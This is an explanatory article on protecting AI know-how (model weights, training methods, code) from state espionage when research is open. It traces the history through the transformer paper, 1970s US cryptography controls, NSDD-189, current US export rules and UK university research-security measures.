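# Protecting AI technology from espionage when research is open, decentralised and industry-driven

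## What AI know-how is and how it spreads

Protecting AI technology from espionage means keeping certain knowledge about how to build and run AI systems away from foreign states and the firms that serve them. States have long guarded military technology this way, but much of it came from their own closed laboratories. Private companies, by contrast, now build nearly all the leading AI systems using decades of published university research, and their staff move between employers and countries.

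Digital Watch's *Free Science at Risk?* (2025) records two accounts of how AI research developed, both from a panel in Davos in January 2025. Kimberly Budil, who directs the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US national security laboratory, said that government laboratories once did most high-risk research, but that private firms now develop powerful technology such as AI and commercial space flight. Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council, which funds basic research in the EU, said that researchers had developed AI in the open for 50 years or more and that nobody had thought of restricting it. Leptin's account fits AI better because most AI research was never closed, whereas space flight had a closed phase that governments still know how to run.

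### What there is to take

Six kinds of know-how can leave an AI developer. They differ in form, in how many people must handle them, and in what someone without much computing power could do with them.

| Kind | Form | Who needs it | Use without large computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the numbers a trained AI model consists of | A very large file or set of files | Few people need the file; most need only the model's answers | High, since running a model costs far less than training one |
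| Algorithmic insights: techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to build | Anything from one sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | Researchers, and often the engineers who apply the technique | Low for training methods, higher for methods that improve a finished model |
| Source code | Text files in shared storage | Most engineers | Some: code for running models helps at once, code for training them does not |
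| Training data | Huge collections of text, images and human ratings | The teams that gather and clean it | Low, though a small, well-chosen set can adjust an existing model |
| Chip and data-centre designs | Drawings, layouts and specifications | Designers, manufacturers, builders | Little until somebody manufactures the chips or builds the centre |
| Tacit knowledge: skill that nobody has written down in full | People's heads | The people doing the work | Low, since much of the skill lies in running very large training jobs |

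Weights are the most complete thing a thief can take, because they embody everything the developer spent on data, methods and computing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), an earlier report by the policy institute RAND, calls them the "crown jewels" for that reason. Sella Nevo, its lead author, says in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that running a language model usually costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A thief might also need the model's exact design and would need some engineering skill, but Nevo considers both minor compared with the cost of producing the weights. The owner also couldn't monitor the stolen copy, so any safeguard that depends on watching what customers ask would no longer work.

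A stolen algorithmic insight, by contrast, helps the thief build better models again and again. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up, illustrates this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Someone who had stolen that method before its publication would have had no model to run, but they could have made all their later models far more usable, provided they had the chips, data and engineers to train them. A thief without those could still have sold the method to someone who had them.

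Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer two years, or three halvings, ahead in methods alone would need roughly an eighth of the computing power for the same result. That saving matters a great deal to a country that cannot buy enough chips. The RAND team points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests after far cheaper training, partly thanks to better algorithms. This example is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

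The six kinds overlap. One training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so securing the code protects only part of it. Stolen chip designs are harder to use, because the thief would still need a factory able to make the chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

Tacit knowledge is the hardest kind of know-how to copy, but the easiest to acquire by hiring people who have it. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (June 2026) described companies racing to automate AI research while placing "extraordinary value" on the few people who know how to direct it.

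### Who builds AI and who publishes it

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Universities produced one alone and five jointly with companies. The research group Epoch AI picks the models on this list by hand, for technical advance, historical importance or citations, so the figures leave out most of the world's AI work, but they do cover the leading edge, which is what matters for protection. A government cannot secure these models by guarding its own buildings, because the weights are on companies' servers and the companies decide how much to spend on security.

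There is also no single company to guard. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba 11, but more than half came from others, including Anthropic, South Korea's LG and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The United States produced 50 and China 30. The people are even more widely spread. Stanford HAI reports about 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,000 in India and 49,000 in Germany, though its data exclude China.

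Chinese institutions contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, and American institutions to 46 (a paper with authors in both countries counts for both). If American developers stopped exchanging ideas with China, they would protect their own work but lose access to good Chinese research.

Anyone can also read a large amount of AI research and code. Researchers worldwide published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. Computer scientists post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, often before any journal has reviewed them. *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 new computer science articles on arXiv that year, though by no means all were about AI. Programmers had also put about 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub by 2025. That total overstates the field's output, since most of the projects are personal experiments and only about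 207,000 had at least ten "stars", which users give to show interest.

Most AI papers are written by people who don't build the leading models. Of the 2024 publications whose authors' affiliation Stanford HAI could establish, 68% came from universities and 11.5% from companies. Companies also withhold much of what an outsider would need to repeat their work. Of the 95 notable models, 80 were released without their training code.

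They still depend on the open part. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) traces modern AI to things that researchers gave away. In the 1980s, researchers openly shared back-propagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each number in a network during training. They also gave away collections of test data such as ImageNet and software such as PyTorch. The institute's directors, who wrote the paper, are defending universities and have an interest in telling the story this way, but Budil made a similar point from inside Livermore, a weapons laboratory that does both classified and open research. Budil found it hard to imagine doing the classified work well without the people and ideas that come in through the open work.

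### Five routes out

Knowledge leaves an AI developer by publication, by collaboration, with staff who change jobs, by theft, and through the developer's own public service.

Publication covers papers, conference talks, released code and open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. It is usually lawful, and US export rules exempt most published research. Collaboration includes joint projects, visiting researchers and work with suppliers. It is also lawful by default, but it becomes unlawful when a partner passes on export-controlled technology without the required licence, and it may become unlawful when a researcher lies to a funder about foreign ties.

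People who change employers may generally take their skills with them, but not files or trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Tacit knowledge is hard to classify as either skill or trade secret. An engineer who spent a year finding out which training methods fail cannot forget the answer, and will avoid those methods in the next job whatever the contract says.

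Theft includes breaking into a network, copying files before resigning and bribing someone to copy them. Taking trade secrets in these ways is a crime in the United States and many other countries.

Public access to models is a newer way for know-how to spread. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, which lets a customer's software send questions to the model and receive answers. Asking questions is lawful, but training another model on the answers, known as distillation, often breaks the provider's terms and is less clearly lawful.

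Espionage is the covert acquisition of protected knowledge for a state or its firms. Engineers in Shenzhen who read a Google paper and build on it are not spying, however much their government benefits, because the paper is public. An employee who copies files to found a start-up, with no state involved, commits theft but not espionage. It becomes espionage if an intelligence service pays the employee for the files.

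Spies can also acquire know-how through collaboration and hiring. A visiting researcher may secretly report unpublished results to a foreign ministry, or a foreign service may place a recruit in a company. From the outside, both look like lawful activity, so measures against spies easily affect people who are only collaborating or changing jobs. Even after a theft is proven, it can be difficult to show that a state was behind it.

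### How the transformer got out

The design behind today's language models shows how far an idea can travel with no espionage at all. In June 2017 eight researchers, all of whom had worked on the project at Google, posted a paper called *Attention Is All You Need*. It described the transformer, a new way for a neural network to process language. Earlier designs commonly stepped through a sentence one word at a time. The transformer compares all the words with one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel and so makes very large models practical. Its central operation fits on one line:

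Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query (Q), a key (K) and a value (V). Multiplying queries by keys scores how relevant each word is to every other word. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function then turns each word's scores into shares that add up to one, which determine how much of each word's value goes into the result.

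The transformer design spread beyond Google through publication. "Attention Is All You Need" came out in 2017 with accompanying code. A year later, OpenAI presented its first GPT model (the T stands for transformer), when most of the eight researchers who wrote the paper still worked at Google. By 2024, other researchers had cited the paper more than 100,000 times.

Staff moves came later and spread a different kind of know-how. All eight authors eventually left Google, most of them to found AI companies. Noam Shazeer co-founded one of these, Character.ai. Google later paid more than $2 billion to hire him back with part of the team, but he left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI. Ashish Vaswani went to Nvidia when it hired the team behind another start-up, Essential AI. Since the formula has been free since 2017, companies that pay such sums are probably buying judgement about what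 to try next, which no paper contains in full.

The other routes mattered little. Collaboration played a small part, since one author, Aidan Gomez, was a University of Toronto student working at Google. Public services such as ChatGPT later showed how much the design could do, but by then anyone could look up how it worked. No theft is known, and there was nothing to gain from stealing the design after it was published in June 2017.

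Google could have tried to keep the transformer secret, but it probably wouldn't have succeeded for long. Experts at a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in 2025 thought an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Google had also built on public research, since the attention mechanism that gave the paper its title grew out of work that a university group in Montreal had published in 2014.

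## Cryptography in the 1970s and the rule that keeps university research open

Google did not need anyone's permission to publish the transformer. American researchers have that freedom partly because of a dispute over cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. The US government tried several ways to restrict academic work in the field, and most failed.

Until the 1970s, cryptography in the United States was mostly the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a tapped line. The two openly choose a large prime number p and a base g. One picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The other picks b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each then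 raises the number they received to the power of their own secret, and both arrive at the same key:

gᵃᵇ mod p

An eavesdropper sees both messages but has no practical way to work out a or b from them if p is large enough. Like the transformer, the idea can be written on one line. The NSA conceded that the two had used no classified material. Its officials still regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes in *Stanford Magazine*.

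### A letter, two secrecy orders and some grants

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing work on encryption could break arms export law. The society was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University where Hellman's group would present more of this work. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the agency's new director, denied that it was trying to suppress research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee also concluded that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative.

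Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who thought publication was lawful but could not promise that a court would agree. Schwartz told him that if he lost, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. He also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, give their own talks, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a professor with tenure. In October Hellman gave their talks while they stood on the stage. No one was prosecuted, and the letter's main effect was to draw coverage of the work in *Science* and the *New York Times*.

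The secrecy orders had a firmer legal basis. Under a 1951 law, the government can bar patent applicants from disclosing their inventions. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received such an order in 1978 for an encryption device. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described its principles to anyone but federal agents, and the Patent Office gave him no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received an order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government withdrew Davida's order in June and the engineers' in October, having delayed the two inventions by some months. The law was of little use against academics, since most publish without applying for a patent.

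Research grants gave the NSA another way to influence cryptography research. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals but would not accept objections without reasons. In 1980 Inman wrote that openly publishing the likely results of two proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would seriously harm national security. The NSA invited both men to discuss funding from the agency instead, but the NSF funded both proposals anyway. Adleman's award required him to submit any result that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for a decision. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the wording and negotiated its own.

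By then the NSA had already missed its best chance, when its reviewers approved an earlier grant that Rivest used to develop RSA, the cipher that went on to protect most encrypted internet traffic. According to the internal history, Rivest's proposal was too general for them to spot the threat. Any system that screens research at the proposal stage has this problem, because the most important results are often ones the applicant did not foresee either.

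### Inman's case and the voluntary review

Inman first tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted one. He then tried persuasion, and continued after he became deputy director of the CIA. In *Classifying Science*, Inman (1982) argued that the harm is much the same whether a foreign government copies technical data from a library journal or gets it from an agent. He also thought academics were inconsistent because they routinely let companies restrict publication to protect trade secrets, yet protested when the government asked for the same to protect national security. He rejected the demand that officials first prove their case in public, arguing that the reasons for secrecy are often more sensitive than the research.

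William Carey, who ran the American Association for the Advancement of Science, replied that censorship on this scale would make American science more like Soviet science, which he considered imitative because of its secrecy. He did not really answer the point about companies. He could have said that researchers can turn down a company's contract and publish elsewhere, but have to obey a law. But Inman was asking for voluntary restraint, and he fairly pointed out that universities had already accepted secrecy when somebody paid for it.

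The compromise came from the Public Cryptography Study Group, a nine-member panel that the American Council on Education convened in 1980 and that included the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but could still ignore the result. Davida, who had received the secrecy order, was the only member to dissent, because he feared that a voluntary system would be the first step to a compulsory one.

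By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a problem in two, which it resolved with the authors. Its officials still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. The review arrangement lasted about a decade. Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

The field stayed open partly because no law, apart from the special statute on nuclear weapons, clearly allowed officials to suppress unclassified research by private citizens, and the First Amendment made a new law risky. Hellman pointed out that researchers would give a hundred talks before they submitted a paper, so reviewing manuscripts would have come late. Businesses also needed encryption to protect their computers, so secrecy would itself have harmed security.

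The NSA had more success controlling products than ideas. While the government was preparing a national encryption standard in the 1970s, the agency tried to get IBM, the designer, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys a brute-force attacker must try, so losing eight bits cut that number by a factor of 256. Export controls also kept strong encryption out of many American products until the end of the 1990s.

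Inman eventually concluded that open research had done less damage than he feared, because few people outside governments bothered to encrypt anything. More than thirty years later, he argued against his earlier position. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he had to decide again, he would ask how quickly the academics could get their systems into use, because foreign spies had stolen parts of the F-35 fighter's design from poorly protected companies.

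### Security by accomplishment

By 1982 the argument had spread from codes to science in general. Officials in the Reagan administration believed that the Soviet Union was using American research to strengthen its military, and the Defense Department helped pay for a study of the problem. A panel of 19 people led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, wrote the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), which became known as the Corson report. One panel member had directed the NSA, and intelligence officers gave the panel secret briefings. The panel's instructions listed artificial intelligence among the fields it might examine.

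The panel found that a great deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union and that some of the losses had done real damage. But nobody could show its members a documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused such a loss. In *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*, Inman (1982) told the Senate that about 70 percent of the militarily useful technology the Soviets had acquired from the West had come through their own and their allies' intelligence services, and only a small percentage through exchanges of scientists and students. He was the best-known advocate of limits on publication, so he had no reason to play down the leak from universities. However, he counted open publications among the sources of the remainder, so his figures do not show that publication was harmless.

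The panel therefore argued for "security by accomplishment", meaning that a country stays safe by keeping ahead rather than by hiding what it knows. Open publication exposes mistakes to the best critics in the world and keeps researchers from repeating others' work. Restrictions also drive good scientists and students out of the restricted fields, which are the ones the military most needs. The panel's main example was the transistor. American researchers freely shared what they knew about it in the early 1950s, and the United States went on to dominate electronics.

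The argument depends on the leader making better use of shared knowledge than its rivals do. That was plausible when the rival was the Soviet Union. The National Academies panel noted that Soviet weapons designers were conservative, and that secrecy inside the Soviet system kept new science from reaching them. The same need not hold for other rivals, and the panel did not claim that it would.

The panel therefore left room for exceptions. It would have allowed restrictions on university research only where a technology met four conditions at once:

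- it was developing fast, with a short time from basic science to application;
- it had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States was the only source, or shared it only with friendly countries whose controls were as secure.

If work met all four criteria but did not justify classification, the panel suggested barring certain foreign nationals from the project or giving the funding agency 60 days to ask for changes to a paper. The university would keep the final say over publication. The panel worried most about practical know-how, especially the "recipe" for manufacturing something. Visitors pick this up by working in a laboratory for months, and seldom from a paper.

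### The 1985 directive and its reaffirmations

President Reagan's government adopted the panel's main conclusion, in a simpler form, in its *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as NSDD-189. The policy applies to federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production.

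Under the directive, the results of such research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that needs to control them for national security must classify them, and must consider doing so before it awards the grant. The directive omits the panel's intermediate controls, which included 60-day reviews and bars on certain nationals. Agencies may impose other restrictions only where a statute provides for them. This exception is wide because export control rests on statute. One critic, in *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, soon complained of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum.

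Officials kept returning to restrictions on unclassified research. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, universities reported more contracts that limited publication or excluded foreign researchers, and more research that agencies labelled "sensitive but unclassified". In June 2008 John Young, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, ordered the armed services to stop restricting unclassified fundamental research (Federation of American Scientists, *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*). Less than two years later his successor, Ashton Carter, issued a nearly identical order, which also told managers to avoid structuring such projects in ways that would bring them under export controls. Aftergood (2010), in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, could not find out what had prompted the order. Both men treated the directive as binding, but it evidently needs repeating.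 In January 2026 the Defense Department, by then renamed the War Department, issued a further memorandum on the security of the research it funds.

Neither the directive nor the memoranda helped people whose work fell under export law. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that source code, the text that programmers write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 a panel of three appeal judges held, by two to one, that the licensing system unlawfully restrained that speech, but the court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, and the suit ended in 2003 without settling the question. Another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger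 v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, although the government can still regulate protected speech to some extent.

The two cases help people who publish AI training code more than people who publish model weights. The judges relied on the fact that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights to learn the ideas in them.

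### Today's export rules, step by step

The Commerce Department now controls exports of most technology that has both civilian and military uses. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the first step is to determine whether the rules apply to the information. They do not apply to published information, which can include journal articles, talks at open conferences and pages on unrestricted websites, according to Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information*. Material from ordinary university courses is also exempt. Encryption is still treated unusually, in that a printed book of encryption source code is outside the rules while the same code on a disk is generally covered.

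Fundamental research has a separate exemption, which protects work before it appears in print. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* requires that the research be of a kind that people ordinarily publish, and that the researchers have not accepted restrictions on it for proprietary or national security reasons. Companies as well as universities can use this exemption. Google's drafts of the transformer paper would have qualified as long as Google meant to publish them freely. The exemption stops covering a result once a company decides to keep it to itself.

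Information covered by the rules is exported when someone sends it abroad. Showing technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States also counts, and is called a "deemed export". This can happen through a conversation or by letting the person inspect an item that reveals the technology. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a deemed export goes to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer from Iran who has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or to people with protected status, such as refugees.

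The last step is to find out whether the export needs a licence, which depends mainly on the Commerce Control List. The list includes advanced AI chips and much of the technology for making them, but it has no general entry for know-how for training AI models. The bureau added the weights of certain advanced closed models in January 2025 but has not enforced that entry since May 2025. Technology that is covered by the rules but not on the list is labelled EAR99 and usually needs no licence unless it is going to an embargoed country, a barred organisation or a forbidden use.

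### One student, two contracts

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student on a visa at an American university finds a way to train language models with a third less computing power. A federal grant pays for the project and the team is free to publish, so the method is the result of fundamental research and export rules do not apply to it. The student can discuss it with anyone in the laboratory and email a draft to a former professor in Beijing months before the paper appears. The funding agency can stop this only by classifying the work or relying on a statute.

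Now suppose that a company funds the work, provides some of its own unpublished training code, and has a contract that lets it veto publication. The results are no longer fundamental research, because the researchers have accepted a restriction for proprietary reasons. The company's code was never exempt, because the exemption does not cover controlled material provided to make the research possible. No export to the student occurs when the student invents something. But if the supervisor shows the student the company's code, or a colleague's unpublished improvement to the method, that is a deemed export to China, and if anyone emails the draft to Beijing, that is an ordinary export.

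The second laboratory would probably still not need a licence today, because a general training method is not on the control list. But the veto removes its protection against future controls. If the Commerce Department listed such methods next year, the first laboratory could carry on, while the second might have to apply for a licence before the supervisor could explain the project to the student.

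Research stays exempt under a milder contract that lets the company delay a paper for a while to file a patent or to check that the paper doesn't accidentally include its confidential information. If the company gives up its veto later, the results qualify again from then on. Researchers also keep the exemption if they agree to a voluntary review by the US government, as the cryptographers did.

### How well the rule fits AI

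The cryptography review would be hard to copy for AI. Wallerstein, who was on the Corson panel's staff, explained that cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and fewer than 100 papers a year. It also had one agency that understood the subject thoroughly because it used the results every day. If officials objected to AI's 250,000 or more papers a year as often as the NSA did to the first 46 it reviewed, they would have about 11,000 disputes a year to settle. The share of AI papers that are dangerous is surely lower, but reviewers would still have to find them among the rest.

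The secrets are also held in a different place now. In 1977 a cryptography paper contained nearly everything a reader needed, and the academics who wrote it had no company secrets to protect and didn't need huge computers. A university paper on AI discloses a method, but not the means to build a leading model with it. The most valuable methods are probably in companies that don't publish them, and the 1985 directive doesn't require them to. Inman complained that academics accepted secrecy from companies but not from the government, and in AI, companies have imposed much of that secrecy on themselves.

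The Corson panel's four conditions lead to a similar conclusion. AI moves quickly from research to use and has military applications, so it easily meets the first two. Most published university work fails the fourth, because China also produces much of the leading research. An unpublished training method at a leading American company might well meet all four.

People who want to keep the rule can point to that Chinese research, which Americans use, and to Budil's remark in January 2025 that Livermore's classified work relies on open science. They can also find some support in the Commerce Department's decision to stop enforcing its January 2025 rule on AI chips and model weights. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) records that the department called the policies behind that rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". But the department was concerned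 with helping American companies sell and innovate, not with university research.

Critics have a good argument that China is a different kind of rival from the Soviet Union. The Soviets were bad at turning published science into weapons, whereas Chinese companies have built competitive models partly from published methods. In September 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party attacked the Pentagon for funding open research that American scientists carried out with Chinese institutions tied to the military. The objection is more to the months of working together than to the papers, and the Corson panel had the same worry about visitors who learn how the work is done.

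The directive is weakest when an agency thinks a project is too sensitive for a particular partner, but not secret. It offers no suitable tool for that case because it leaves out the middle ground that the panel had proposed. Restoring some of that middle ground for a few joint projects would be a smaller change than reviewing papers, and easier to defend. Abolishing the directive would do little to protect the leading models, because it covers only federally funded research and companies built nearly all of those models with their own money.

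## The British review of security in university AI research

The British government has some controls short of classification that the American directive leaves out. It can vet certain foreign researchers before they start work, and it can stop a university from licensing code to a particular partner. Megan Hughes and colleagues nevertheless concluded in *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem* (2025) that university AI research urgently needed better protection. They put much of the blame on ordinary academic habits.

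Hughes works at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security led the study. Researchers at Cardiff University co-authored it, according to the university's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025). DIGIT's *UK’s AI Research Ecosystem Needs Heightened Security, Report Finds* describes the study as the first of its kind to focus on AI.

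The authors considered China, Russia, North Korea and Iran the main threats. They worried about espionage, theft and "duplicitous collaboration", in which a research partner conceals its real purpose. AI research attracts such partners partly because it often uses sensitive data and partly because others can repurpose its results. Say's *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research* gives the example of a tool that detects misuse of AI, which attackers could study to learn how to avoid detection.

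### How academic habits expose research

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* reports the study's finding that academic journals often reject papers submitted without data and code. Sharing these files lets other researchers check the results, but it also helps anyone who wants to rebuild the system and misuse it. Companies are under less pressure to share and mostly keep their training code private.

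Career incentives also encourage researchers to share their work. Universities hire and promote people largely for what they publish, so a researcher who holds back a result for security reasons loses the credit and may see another group publish it first. Academics also share a lot of work informally early in a project, before anybody has thought about who should see it.

Holding back only the dangerous work requires knowing which work is dangerous, and Hughes and colleagues found that researchers struggle to foresee how somebody might exploit an early result. Even the NSA's specialists saw no threat in the proposal that led to RSA.

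Checking a foreign partner is a more practical problem, but it is expensive. An academic may have to find out whether a partner's laboratory also works for an army, without being told what the security services know about it. Clear answers are harder to get because several government departments deal with research security, and their guidance is not binding. Times Higher Education's *Academics’ time increasingly taken up with research security* cites a 2023 survey that put British universities' spending on such checks at nearly £11 million a year. Across roughly 140 universities, that would average under £80,000 each, enough for one or two members of staff.

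Lack of money leads some academics to accept funding from dubious sources and others to leave for better-paid jobs with organisations that may have links to hostile states. Security training won't do much about either problem.

### What the study recommended

Several of the 13 recommendations would shift work from academics to the government, which knows more about the threat. The science department would work with the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises organisations on security, to regularly tell universities which foreign institutions it considered high-risk. The NPSA would also declassify and publish cases of threats that officials had intercepted or disrupted. Universities would record their checks on partners in a shared repository. TechRadar's *Nation-state threats are targeting UK AI research* also mentions a classified map of AI research in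 higher education.

The list and the repository seem the most useful of these. Without them, twenty universities can investigate the same laboratory separately and reach different answers. But universities might treat the list as a blacklist and drop harmless projects, and a foreign intelligence service could work through an institution that wasn't on it.

Under other recommendations, universities would have to train new staff and postgraduate researchers in research security before they could receive grants, and research-intensive universities would set up committees to help staff assess risky projects. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, would offer grants for security work. The government would also standardise the terms of its grants so that researchers know which rules to follow.

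Hughes and colleagues also wanted the major AI journals to adopt a standard risk assessment before publication, in line with existing ethics reviews. American cryptographers tried something similar in the 1980s. The proposal has the same weakness, because a paper is often already on arXiv by the time a journal checks it. A university check before anyone posts the paper would have a better chance of working, which is an argument for the committees.

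The study called on the government to work with journals on reducing their bias towards research with public data and code. A journal could, for instance, let its reviewers run the code in confidence. Readers would then have to trust the reviewers, but that is a smaller loss than not publishing the paper.

### One joint project under British rules

Suppose a British university and a Chinese university with military ties want to build a program that detects phishing emails written by AI. The British university has some working code and a collection of real emails from companies.

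The two professors begin by discussing early results on video calls. There is no contract yet and nobody has applied for a visa, so only export controls could apply. Britain requires a licence to send listed military and dual-use technology abroad, including by electronic means. General methods for training AI are mostly not on the lists. Published information and basic scientific research are exempt in any case, but the research exemption is narrower than the American one for fundamental research because it excludes work with a specific practical aim, such as this detector. The government can also require a licence for unlisted technology that it suspects will serve the military of certain countries, including China, but it would have to know about the calls to do so.

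After some months the universities draft an agreement that lets the Chinese side use the British code. The agreement comes under the National Security and Investment Act, which took effect in January 2022 and allows the government to examine acquisitions that threaten national security and, if necessary, block or undo them. AI is one of the Act's 17 sensitive areas. A buyer who takes more than 25% of an AI company must normally notify the government and wait for approval. This duty covers only stakes in organisations, not assets, which include source code, algorithms and licences to use them.

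The government's guidance for universities, *National Security and Investment Act* (2024), includes a very similar example, in which an academic institution with known foreign military ties gains the right to use another's intellectual property. Officials may "call in" the deal for assessment if they reasonably suspect a risk, but neither institution has to tell them about it. The assessment takes 30 working days, which officials can extend by 45. The guidance says the government expects to impose conditions or block deals only rarely.

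A British professor can ask the Research Collaboration Advice Team, a government service, about the law and the risks of working with a particular partner. Its advisers may well suggest notifying the government voluntarily, but they cannot require it. A cautious university would probably follow their advice, though a university that needs the partner's money has a reason not to ask for it.

The Act also does not cover donations. If the Chinese university gives money for a new laboratory and gains no rights over the laboratory or its results, the government cannot call in the gift, even if it makes the British researchers more willing to talk.

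The last control is the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), under which the Foreign Office vets some foreign students and researchers. Nationals of 38 countries are exempt, including all EU members, the United States, Japan and Singapore. For everyone else, the *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* and the Foreign Office's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, lead to rather uneven results:

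| Person joining the detector project | Needs an ATAS certificate? |
|---|---|
| Chinese doctoral student in AI | Yes |
| Chinese student on a taught master's course in AI | No |
| Chinese researcher on a Skilled Worker visa | Yes, if the job is on the list of occupations and includes AI research at PhD level |
| The same researcher on a Global Talent visa | No |
| Chinese professor visiting for six months to do research | Yes |
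| Chinese programmer on a Skilled Worker visa | Generally no, because programming jobs are not on the list |
| Researcher with a Singaporean passport | No |
| The partner's staff working from China | No |

A certificate takes at least 30 working days, and there is no fast track. The student must apply again if the course content or main supervisor changes, which is awkward in a field where projects change every few months. The exemption for Global Talent visas is hard to justify on security grounds, since Britain created that visa for leading researchers, who have the most valuable knowledge. The exemption makes more sense as a way to compete for them.

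ATAS also has a narrower purpose than its list of subjects suggests: to stop people from acquiring knowledge for weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional military technology. Officials could plausibly refuse a student who planned to return to a weapons laboratory, but they would have much less reason to refuse one who might take a cheaper training method to a Chinese internet company.

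Know-how is most likely to escape these controls when it is unpublished and not on any export list, and the partner's staff learn it without coming to Britain. The Investment Act defines an asset broadly enough to include ideas and techniques, but officials can only examine a transfer they know about, and a conversation leaves no contract for them to review. Once a journal has published the detector's code, the partner can download it like anyone else. The calls gave the partner a lead of some months and an understanding of why the British team's earlier attempts had failed. Publication would not give the partner the emails from companies, because the university never meant to publish them.

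### The evidence of targeting

Public evidence that foreign states are stealing AI research from British universities is fairly thin. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* reports that MI5 briefed university heads in April 2024 on hostile states trying to steal intellectual property. It also cites Microsoft's warning that almost half of British higher education institutions were suffering breaches or cyberattacks every week. That figure is weak evidence of AI espionage, since it isn't specific to AI and criminals attack universities too. The article also mentions the 2023 attack on the University of Manchester, but those attackers threatened to release the data they had taken, which suggests extortion. The request for declassified cases also suggests that academics have had few to look at.

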